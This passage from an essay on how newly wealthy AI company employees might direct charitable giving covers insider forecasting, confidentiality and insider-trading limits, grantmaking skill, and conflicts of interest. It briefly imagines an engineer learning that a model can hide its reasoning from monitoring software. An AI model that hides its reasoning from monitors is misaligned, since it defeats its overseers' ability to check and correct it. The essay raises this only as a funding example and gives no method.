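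These leads are short compared with the delays in the donors' own giving. The longest is 12 weeks, so a fact that staff learned on the day Anthropic listed would be public by mid-February 2027, about three months before the lock-up on most shares has to end. Staff who had sold shares earlier could still use the fact in their giving before it became public.

### Do insiders forecast better?

Even when a fact becomes public quickly, the people who saw it first may understand better where AI is going. If so, their forecasts should be more accurate than outsiders'.

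Amodei made an unusually testable prediction in March 2025. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported that week that he had said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. More than six months later, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20 to 25% of code put into use. The gap later narrowed. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (March 2026) suggested that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines, although many of them belonged to programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

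Redwood Research used a more generous test, counting only code written at Anthropic. In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% in May 2026. A Chinese financial news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reported more than 90% of contributions for September 2026. If these measures are comparable, the forecast came true 14 to 18 months after Amodei made it, instead of three to six. The true date may be a little earlier, because Anthropic's method misses some of the code that Claude writes. Redwood's October 2025 guess of 9 to 15 months was closer than Amodei's.

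Redwood also scored the forecast. It took Amodei to mean that there was about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which left 35% for what happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 70% would have scored one bit better, since each bit is a doubling of the probability given to the true outcome. Redwood estimated that its own author would have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit.

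Anthropic staff's descriptions of the present were more surprising than the missed deadline. In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". An employee told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Redwood called plainly false. The disagreement was partly about what to count, since Anthropic later explained that its leaders' figures included scripts and experimental code. Still, an outsider working from public statements and private conversations had described the company's code more carefully than its chief executive had.

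Outsiders did worse in 2026. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete half of the time. It forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a person 16 hours. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that METR had already measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least six months earlier than forecast.

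METR estimated that, overall, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

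Mowshowitz said he wasn't surprised, because AI company staff had been warning openly that progress was speeding up. In 2025, Redwood had advised readers to put little trust in Amodei's casual statements, partly because he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast. Someone who discounted insiders' claims for that reason would have judged the pace of progress well in 2025 but badly in 2026.

Anthropic also appears to have erred in the other direction. In April 2026 it estimated that staff productivity gains would have to be about ten times as large as those it was seeing to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, found this very hard to believe in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. Seven months later, METR found that the pace of progress had roughly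 doubled, mostly because of AI. Unless the productivity gain had grown enormously since April, Redwood was closer, even though it had less information.

Anthropic's most important forecast isn't due yet. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood, which proposed judging the forecast in July 2027, gave it a 6% chance, partly because it thought such a system would have to automate AI research almost completely. Claude's August figures were still well short of that.

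A few forecasts from one company are not enough to show whether insiders are better forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, asks larger groups of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI industry professionals for predictions about AI. In the first rounds, the institute found no systematic differences between these groups. If working in the industry gave people special insight into the next few years, their predictions should have differed from the others'.

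An earlier study by the institute did find a benefit from expertise. In 2022 it asked AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave an average chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so both groups were far too low, but the experts were closer. This supports asking people who know the technology, though many of them work at universities and nonprofits.

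### What employees' share trades reveal

Finance researchers have tested employees' knowledge on a much larger scale by studying when staff trade their own company's shares. If ordinary employees know things that investors don't, the share price should tend to rise after they buy and fall after they sell.

*Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (2016), by Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen, examines employee stock purchase plans, which let staff buy company shares with part of their pay, usually at a discount. It compares total purchases by employees below executive level with the company's later share performance. Heavy buying tended to come before higher returns, so these employees as a group knew something that the share price did not yet reflect.

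Steven Huddart and Mark Lang's *Information Distribution within Firms* (2003) examines employee stock option records from seven companies. These options give staff the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and employees who expect the share price to fall have a reason to exercise them early and sell the shares. Returns tended to be weaker after months in which staff exercised many options. The decisions of both junior and senior employees were informative, so useful knowledge was spread widely through the companies.

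Both studies combine the decisions of many people, each of whom may know little about the whole company. Donations would pool knowledge in the same way only if staff decided separately where to give.

Employees also make large mistakes about their own companies. In *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), Shlomo Benartzi studied how staff invested their retirement savings. Staff put about 10% of the contributions they controlled into their company's shares where those shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% where they had done best. Their allocations didn't predict later returns, so staff were following past success. AI company staff have just seen the value of their shares rise enormously, and could make the same mistake when judging their employer's approach to safety.

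Employees who trade their company's shares also get feedback much sooner than donors do. If they misjudge the company's sales, they find out when it reports its results, but a donor may never learn whether a safety project reduced the risk of a disaster. The trading studies' findings about employees' knowledge of business prospects may therefore not extend to their knowledge of AI risk.

### What staff may do with what they know

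Employees who learn something important still have to follow their contracts and the law. Confidentiality agreements generally forbid staff from sharing unpublished information about models, research and incidents. They don't usually restrict where staff donate, so an employee can use confidential information to choose a grant as long as she doesn't disclose it.

That restriction is a serious handicap in grantmaking. Suppose an engineer knows that the next model can hide its reasoning from monitoring software. She can fund a nonprofit that works on the problem, but she can't tell its researchers which method fails or why, so they may spend a year testing it. She also can't explain her choice to an adviser, who might know of a better team, or to another donor, who might have shared the cost.

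Former employees may be cautious too, because people in the industry have learned that speaking freely could cost them a lot of money. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former staff from them.

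Staff may withhold information even when no contract requires it. When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to join Anthropic, he showed his farewell essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. He said so in the essay, and added that he was speaking only for himself. Showing it to them was a reasonable courtesy, but a donor on an AI company's staff who had the same habit would be slow to tell a grantmaker that the company's safety work was failing.

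Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities violations, and forbids employers to stop anyone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. An engineer who thinks her company is hiding a danger may therefore be able to alert the authorities, but neither law protects her if she gives the evidence to a charity adviser to support a grant recommendation.

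Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the rules on insider trading. Employees may not trade the company's shares on important information that the public doesn't have, and may be liable if they pass it to someone who trades on it. A cash grant to a nonprofit is not a trade, so these rules don't stop employees from using such information to decide where to give. But the rules make it riskier to explain a grant to an adviser or co-funder, who may own shares in AI companies. They can also delay a grant. Before the listing, Anthropic was reportedly considering requiring rank-and-file staff to sell only through trading plans set in advance. An employee with such a plan who discovers an urgent problem can't quickly sell extra shares to pay for work on it.

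Gifts of shares are less clear-cut. In *Insider Giving* (2021), S. Burcu Avci, Cindy Schipani, Nejat Seyhun and Andrew Verstein examined share gifts in US listed companies since 1986. They found that large shareholders gave shares just before the price fell suspiciously often, and concluded that many had probably received inside information. They also found signs that some donors had falsified the date of the gift.

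The donors gained the advantage because a US donor can usually deduct the market value of long-held shares on the day of the gift. If she gives shares worth $1 million and the price then falls by 30%, she still deducts $1 million, while a charity that kept the shares has $700,000. In 2022 the SEC warned that gifts made using private information could count as fraud in some circumstances, and it now requires directors and senior officers to report gifts of their company's shares within two business days. Private information helped these donors time their gifts but didn't help them choose a charity.

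### Which grant decisions early knowledge improves

Early knowledge is most useful for deciding how urgently to give. If AI progress doubles in speed, two years will bring as much progress as four used to, and the findings of a two-year research project may be out of date before anyone can use them. An employee who suspected in August 2026 what METR published in November could have begun to favour six-month projects over three-year ones, and to give at once instead of saving, about 12 weeks before an outsider who read METR's report on the day it appeared. Those 12 weeks matter for a project that has to finish before the next model arrives, but they are only about 8% of the length of a three-year research programme.

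Inside knowledge can also help staff choose which technical problems to fund. They may see that a safety method works on small models but fails on large ones, or that a problem outsiders worry about has become easy to fix. Since they can't describe what they saw, this knowledge helps most when outside researchers have already written proposals. An engineer can then choose the one that addresses a failure she has seen, without revealing anything. If nobody has proposed the right project, she would have to describe it herself, which would make the secret hard to keep.

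Early knowledge does little to improve most policy grants. Seeing an unreleased model may persuade a donor that new laws are urgent, but it won't teach her how to get them passed. Company policy staff are a partial exception. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and the employees involved knew about it before it leaked in autumn 2026. They could have warned the groups that defend state laws, if their contracts had allowed it and they had wanted to oppose their employer.

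Knowing about AI models before outsiders do helps donors least in choosing an organisation. An AI company employee can't learn about a nonprofit's staff or budget from a model's test results, so they have to ask, like any other donor.

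## Do newly rich donors know how to choose grants?

Most AI company staff have never chosen grants for a living. They already have some of the knowledge the work requires, but learning the rest takes practice, contacts and time, and many have little of these. Their inexperience matters only if experienced grantmakers choose better and the new donors make the choices themselves.

### What a grantmaker does

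Grantmakers start by finding people to fund. A single public call for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Grantmakers also go to conferences, read new research and ask its authors what they would do with a million dollars. Sometimes they think of an organisation that ought to exist and look for someone to start it. An engineer at an AI company may be good at seeing what is missing and may have colleagues who could lead the project, but she is less likely to know a suitable lawyer or former congressional aide.

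Technical knowledge helps most with the next task, judging the plan. The grantmaker needs to know whether the idea makes sense, whether somebody has tried it before and what is likely to go wrong. Grantmakers in AI safety can rarely decide by calculation alone, so they rely heavily on rules of thumb, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants.

Technical knowledge is less useful for judging people. A donor who has it can tell whether an applicant is a good researcher, but not whether he can run an organisation. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an applicant whose last project fell apart because he screamed at his staff, but who has since had anger management training and seems to get on with his new team. Applicants supply much of the information about themselves and may leave out the worst, so grantmakers also talk to people who have worked with them.

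A grantmaker then asks what would happen without the grant. Suppose a project needs $1 million and there is an 80% chance that another funder would pay for it. If that funder would have paid, the grant only frees its $1 million for its next-best project. But if other funders have already turned the project down, they may know something bad about it. The donor therefore needs to know whether other funders would support the project and why any have declined. The speed of the decision can also matter. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation with Coefficient Giving's money. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

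Finally, the grantmaker sets terms and follows up. She may pay for one project or the whole organisation, and may hold back part of the money until the recipient reaches a milestone. Afterwards she might speak to the recipient every other week or once a year. An engineer could set better technical milestones than most people, but follow-up mainly takes time. Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that he spent a third of his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving on things other than making grants, such as advising recipients on strategy and helping them hire.

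### Can anyone pick winners?

Experts have some ability to tell which projects will succeed, so a donor's inexperience could matter. The largest test again comes from the US National Institutes of Health. Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008, which its committees had scored from 0, the best, to 100. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, training and institution. A score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' records.

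*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range where most of the NIH's difficult decisions now fall. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a project from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that the two studies may show that committees can recognise the top 2% and the weak applications but can't rank the ones in between.

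The two results are compatible because citations vary so much. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43, while the standard deviation was 574. A 15% improvement would benefit a funder that makes a very large number of grants, but a donor who makes five would hardly notice it. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 2,800 grants in each of two groups. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, so its grantmakers could be 15% better than amateurs, or no better, and their record might not show which.

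The reviewers in these studies were working scientists who judged proposals part-time, so they resemble company engineers more than they resemble professional grantmakers. Their success is mildly encouraging for AI-enriched donors who choose among written proposals. But it isn't evidence of how well those donors would find projects that nobody has proposed, which is where professional grantmakers say they add the most value.

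The best-known evidence that grantmakers can find or create good projects comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. Its staff tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, wrote that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. A funder working down a fixed list of projects, best first, would have expected that figure to fall, so the new staff seem to have found or created good projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded. In one case, a researcher asked Mendel for $10,000 to run an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million to attempt something larger, and they founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct.

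But this is the team's opinion of its own work, in a post meant to attract job applicants, and few of the 2025 grants could have shown results by then. The field was also growing, so good projects may have become easier to find. Individual success stories are limited evidence too. Hazell's main example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that students were running as a side project. The programme began with five fellows and became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time. To judge the skill behind that grant, one would also have to count the small grants of 2019 that achieved little.

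### A few dozen people

Few professional grantmakers work on AI safety. In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if managers, advisers and people in related jobs are included. He called the estimate low-confidence and said it took him 20 minutes. He expected grants of more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million for each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers. If AI-enriched donors gave 1% of the $248 billion from Anthropic's three channels to AI safety over five years, and nobody hired more grantmakers, the amount per grantmaker would rise to about $25 million to $50 million a year.

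Coefficient Giving is already stretching its staff. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects a total of more than $1 billion for 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its grantmakers now spend less time investigating each grant, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation. Quicker decisions probably reduce professional grantmakers' advantage over a careful newcomer, though the professionals still have what they learned from earlier grants.

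People disagree about whether grantmakers are scarce. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that they are. Marcus Abramovitch commented that if about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants, each grantmaker had only 28 people to look after, many of them at companies that need no grants. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied that the slow part was bringing new people into the field and helping them start organisations. That is plausible, but most of the people who describe a shortage have worked for Coefficient Giving, and several were trying to recruit.

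Newcomers can learn grantmaking fairly quickly. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had hired several people during or soon after university, and that within 18 months all of them had directed large sums and helped set strategy. These hires had come through a competitive process and worked full-time, and experienced colleagues approved their grants. An engineer who chooses grants in her spare time has none of these advantages, so she could remain inexperienced for much longer.

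### What happened to earlier technology fortunes

Technology donors have made large first gifts before, and researchers have measured what followed some of them. Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised $100 million to the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, in 2010, and other private donors matched it. The governor and mayor led the changes, which included a new teachers' contract, more charter schools and the closure of weak schools.

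*School District Reform in Newark* (Chin, Kane and colleagues) compared the progress of Newark's pupils with that of similar pupils elsewhere in the state. Progress fell substantially in the first three years, as Chalkbeat's *The $100 million question* (2017) reported. By the fifth year, pupils were making greater gains in English than before the reforms, but their gains in maths had not changed significantly. About 62% of the improvement in English came from pupils moving to schools that were already better. In maths, these moves offset what would otherwise have been a decline.

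There are reasons to be cautious about even this mixed result. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, pointed out that Zuckerberg and Chan's foundation had paid for the research. New Jersey also changed its tests during the period, and the Fordham Institute's *The positive effects of Newark's education reforms* suggested that this might explain part of the gains. The comparison pupils took the new tests too, so the change would matter only if the new tests suited Newark's pupils better. The $200 million was only about 4% of the district's budget over five years, according to THE Journal's *Newark School Reform Shows Mixed Impact* (2017), so the figures reflect the effect of a political programme more than that of a gift. Zuckerberg's main choice was to back two politicians and their plan, which is a kind of delegation.

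MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares, has given away money faster than almost anyone. In five years she gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations, mostly without warning and with no conditions on how or when to spend it. Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) studied the results in *Breaking the Mold* for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. Only 7% of the 813 recipients who answered the survey expected a lot of difficulty in covering continuing costs, though many foundation leaders had feared that gifts of this size would leave recipients with costs they couldn't sustain. Only 2% reported a major problem with the gift. In tax filings from a larger group, recipients' spending grew by nearly 50% in two years, about twice as fast as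 at comparable nonprofits, and they had twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

Scott gave quickly, but her team still researched organisations before contacting them, looking for stable finances, several years of results, evidence of impact and experienced leaders. The typical recipient in the survey had 50 staff and a budget of $7 million. This method seems to avoid disasters, but it would have ruled out MATS in 2019, along with most new AI safety groups. Recipients spent the money more slowly than Scott gave it. By mid-2024, the typical organisation that received its gift in 2020 had spent 60% of it, which is prudent for a food bank but may be too slow for a project that has to finish before the next generation of AI models.

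The study can't establish whether Scott chose the best recipients. Most of its evidence about impact comes from the recipients, who have reason to be grateful, and 32% of them weren't collecting any information on how the gift affected the people they serve. Organisations that her team picked for their strength might also have grown faster than others even without her money. The Center itself received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the research.

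Experience doesn't guarantee success either. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation had been giving to American schools for most of a decade when it began a programme in 2009 to improve teaching in three school districts and four groups of charter schools. The schools were to score every teacher and use the scores to decide whom to hire, train, promote and dismiss. By 2016 the programme had cost $597 million, of which the foundation paid $237 million. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that, with minor exceptions, pupils did no better than those at similar schools outside the programme. By the end, most sites rated only 1 to 2% of their teachers ineffective, so the scores gave them little reason to change who was teaching.

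Three of the four states introduced similar rules for all their schools at about the same time, so the comparison may hide some benefit. The final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), also lists possible reasons for the failure, including incomplete implementation, too little time and a flawed theory of how the programme would work. A donor who chooses recipients well will still fail if the plan's central idea is wrong. But the foundation did commission an independent evaluation and let the disappointing results be published, which a busy individual donor might never do.

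Newark's pupils eventually made gains in English, while those in the more experienced donor's programme mostly made none. The projects were too different for this comparison to prove much, but these cases don't support a general rule that newcomers waste their money. The more useful lesson, from Scott, is that a first-time donor with good researchers can give quickly to established organisations at little risk, but is likely to find it much harder to pick new ones.

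### How AI company staff have chosen so far

Some AI workers are already giving, and the largest known example is for farmed animals, a cause unrelated to AI. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farmed animals, estimates that donors with ties to the AI industry gave about $40 million to help them in 2026. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) traces much of the momentum to an interview Bollard gave to the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2025. Patel offered to match $250,000 in donations through FarmKind, a donation platform, and listeners used up the offer in less than two days. He and Bollard then organised informal dinners with employees at AI companies, including OpenAI.

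Patel's own campaign raised $2.3 million, equal to about 6% of the $40 million, so most of the money must have come by other routes. Bollard said that young AI donors were much more willing than others to sign a million-dollar cheque, which counts against the fear that the new money will sit unused for years. It also suggests that being persuaded over dinner by someone they trust can matter more than a long comparison of charities. The donors may still have chosen well, because Bollard has worked on farm animal welfare for a decade. But if so, they relied on the knowledge of a current funder's grantmaker, not on their own knowledge of AI.

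Newly rich donors who still have jobs have little time to investigate grants. David Callahan, the editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and have too many options. Suppose an engineer can spare five hours a week and needs 20 hours to investigate a grant. She can make 13 grants a year. At the listing price, the staff pledges and company match come to about $25 million for each participating employee. If each grant were $250,000, she would need almost eight years to give away an average share. She could finish sooner by making much larger grants, which would favour big organisations, or by asking someone else to choose.

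### Leaving the choice to an adviser

Delegating to an adviser deals with inexperience immediately, because the adviser already knows the organisations, has time to investigate them and can follow up. Delegation is also common. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025 for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the previous year's figure. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

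But the grants are then only as well informed as the adviser. In the earlier invented example, a current funder would make 55 good grants per 100 in two years, and a new donor would make 50 or 60. If the new donor let that funder direct her money, 55 of her grants per 100 would be good, which is better than 50 but worse than 60. An independent funder who waited because he expected her to be better informed would have been waiting for money that Coefficient Giving, or a similar adviser, was going to direct.

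A new donor can still choose among advisers, but they may offer less fresh judgement than they seem to. Hazell, for example, left Coefficient Giving in 2026 to work on grantmaking strategy at the Astralis Foundation, one of the alternative advisers. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders who could correct its blind spots. As Transformer observed, Anthropic's employees can do this only if they don't leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving.

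Delegation also sends more money to the same few dozen people. Unless these people hire, they will give each grant less attention, and the quality that led the donor to delegate may fall. The best candidates may include AI company staff willing to leave their jobs, whose technical knowledge would then improve everyone's grants.

### Sharing the decision

A donor can keep the decisions she is good at and delegate the others. Suppose a grant succeeds only if it addresses a useful question and goes to a capable team. In this invented example, an engineer picks a useful question 70% of the time and a capable team 50% of the time, and an adviser's rates are the reverse. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, either of them alone succeeds with 35% of grants, so the engineer gains nothing by delegating both decisions. If she picks the question and the adviser picks the team, 49% of their grants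 succeed.

This arrangement also suits people who can't reveal what they know. An engineer could ask her adviser to put half the money into research on monitoring AI systems and to prefer projects that finish within six months, without explaining why. But the adviser couldn't check her reasons or tell how strong they were. If she also decides how much goes to policy work, any bias from her shares in her company or her loyalty to it affects the whole budget, even if the adviser picks the recipients well. That bias would do less damage if she set priorities only within technical research.

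Donors could also work as part-time evaluators, much as scientists do for the National Institutes of Health. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Tallinn and others, already hires temporary grantmakers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has been one of them, described the job in a reply to Muehlhauser as a month or two of investigation followed by grants worth millions of dollars. He asked Coefficient Giving why it needs so many full-time grantmakers if this works, and whether the fund should stop if it doesn't.

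Muehlhauser replied that the fund mostly responds to applications, which takes much less time than creating new organisations. Many of its recipients were groups that Coefficient Giving was also happy to support, so part-time evaluators can evidently recognise organisations that professionals rate highly. He doubted some of the other grants because of specific things he knew, and wondered whether people with more time would have made them. A reader suggested that he share what he knew with the fund. That could prevent some bad grants, but would also make the fund's choices depend more on Coefficient Giving's opinions.

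## Do shares and loyalty shape what AI company staff fund?

An engineer who chooses her own grants, or sets priorities for an adviser, may favour her employer because she could lose money if a grant succeeds. She may also unknowingly interpret evidence in the company's favour, or want to support colleagues she likes. And because people who think a company does harm tend not to work there, its staff as a group may lean in its favour even if the job has changed nobody's mind. Selling her shares would remove most of the financial risk but not the other influences.

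### What a grant could cost the donor

Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and has promised to give away 80% of them, as Anthropic's founders have. She is considering a $1 million grant to a group that wants governments to pause the development of more powerful AI. The grant would leave her with $2 million in shares to keep and $7 million to give away. If it raised the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, which is a generous assumption, and a pause would halve the share price, her expected loss would be $1,000 on the shares she keeps and $3,500 on the shares she will give away.

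The $1,000 is her private interest and shouldn't affect her choice of grant. The $3,500 would have gone to other charities, so even an unselfish donor should count it as a cost, but it is less than half a percent of the grant.

The same grant would cost a founder far more. At the listing price, the founders' pledges average about $16 billion each, which implies an average holding of about $20 billion. The expected loss is then $2 million for the founder personally and $8 million for the causes he plans to support. With the $1 million grant added, those causes would have $9 million less, so to justify the grant he would have to think that $1 million for the pause group did as much good as $9 million spent elsewhere.

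An employee might also count what other donors would lose. Across the $248 billion in Anthropic's three channels, the expected loss is $124 million. If 1% of that loss would have gone to AI safety, the field's expected loss is $1.24 million, slightly more than the grant. So the prospect that the company's success will pay for more safety work later can be a serious argument against funding a pause. But the argument's strength depends on how much good that later money would do compared with a pause, and her stake could distort her judgement of that.

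Her job may matter more to her than the share price. Suppose she has $5 million in shares that she'll receive only if she stays, and being known as a donor to the pause group would raise her chance of losing her job by one percentage point. Her expected loss would be $50,000, which is 50 times the loss on the shares she plans to keep. She could avoid most of this risk by giving anonymously.

### Reading the evidence in one's own favour

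People can misjudge evidence in their own favour even when they are trying to be accurate. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes a series of experiments on this. Pairs of students read the same documents from a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist hit by a car was suing the driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned one student in each pair to the motorcyclist's side and the other to the driver's. Both students predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and then tried to agree on a settlement.

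The students on the motorcyclist's side predicted awards about $14,500 higher on average than their opponents did. In a later experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the documents, but only 6% failed when they learned them afterwards. The bias therefore seems to arise mainly while people take in the evidence. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures from 35% to 4%.

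AI company staff resemble the students who knew their side before they started reading, because they learn much of what they know about AI risk while working for an AI company. They may be less biased than the students, because they have years to examine the evidence and some of their colleagues disagree with them. But they have much more at stake than a student negotiating for half an hour.

It is hard to tell from a conclusion alone whether motivated reasoning produced it. Transformer quoted Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, arguing for approaches that help companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics see motivated reasoning in this, but someone with no stake might reach the same view, because a modest safety measure that every company adopts could do more good than a failed campaign for a pause. A donor's opinion from before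 she joined the company would be better evidence. If she used to favour a pause and changed her mind soon after joining, she should be able to say which new facts persuaded her.

### Attachment to the company

Research on retirement savings suggests that employees' attachment to their company can affect expensive decisions. *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice* (Cohen, 2009) compared staff at companies that run a single business with staff at conglomerates, which own several unrelated ones. Conglomerate staff have to buy shares in the whole group rather than just the business they work for, so if people invest partly out of loyalty, staff at single-business companies should buy more. They put 10 percentage points (75%) more of their retirement contributions into company shares, which implies about 23% of contributions compared with 13%.

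Staff at a single-business company may buy its shares because they know more about its prospects, rather than out of loyalty. But in Benartzi's 2001 study, employees' purchases of company shares didn't predict later returns. Cohen concluded that loyalty cost employees a lot of money. A loyal AI company employee might keep her charitable money in the company's shares for too long, or trust its safety plans too much.

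Political donations are a closer comparison because the donor chooses a cause. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2017), in *Do CEOs Affect Employees’ Political Choices?*, found that employees of US companies gave almost three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. The study covers 1999 to 2014, according to Bocconi University's *The Political Influence of CEOs*.

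Staff may give like their chief executive because they already agree, perhaps because both want what is good for their industry. To test this, Babenko and colleagues looked at what happened when chief executives left, including through retirement or death. The link between the chief executive's gifts and the staff's gifts remained, so the chief executive's influence probably explains at least part of it.

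The published version of the study (2020) also found that a company's shares did significantly better when candidates backed by its chief executive won than when candidates backed by its employees won. Employees' gifts therefore matched shareholders' interests less closely than chief executives' gifts did. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a typical employee has little to lose if the share price falls and a founder has a great deal to lose.

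### Who joins and who leaves

A company's staff can share a bias even if nobody's views change after joining, because people's views can affect whether they join. Suppose AI researchers estimate what share of a safety budget should go to policy work. Their errors are random, so the estimates are right on average, and they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only researchers with below-average estimates are willing to work at an AI company, the staff's average estimate will be about 8 points too low.

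Departures can strengthen the effect. Babenko and colleagues found that employees whose donations differed from their chief executive's preferences were more likely to leave. Fedaseyeu and colleagues noted in a later summary that the data didn't show whether employees had resigned or been fired.

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. They were more worried about AI than most people in the technology industry, but thought it was acceptable for a careful company to build it. A group selected for both views may give generously to AI safety but undervalue work that assumes no company should be building such systems. Anthropic's donation match also gives early employees' donations extra weight. Newer staff may have joined for other reasons, and Nolan's sources said the company had at times struggled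 to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

### OpenAI staff against their president

Election filings are the best public record of what AI company staff choose to fund. US campaigns and super PACs must name donors whose gifts total more than $200. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates.

Much of the money went into one congressional race in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had championed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI to report on safety. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors and executives, opposed him. Its major early supporters included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Brockman and his wife Anna had promised it $50 million. An affiliated group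 spent $6 million against Bores, who lost the primary in June 2026.

Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for the news site Mission Local. They found no OpenAI employees whose giving matched Brockman's. Sixteen gave Bores a total of $86,000. Two gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supported Bores. One of its donors, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 to another group that supported him. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, counted seven current staff who had given Guardrails Alliance a total of more than $215,000.

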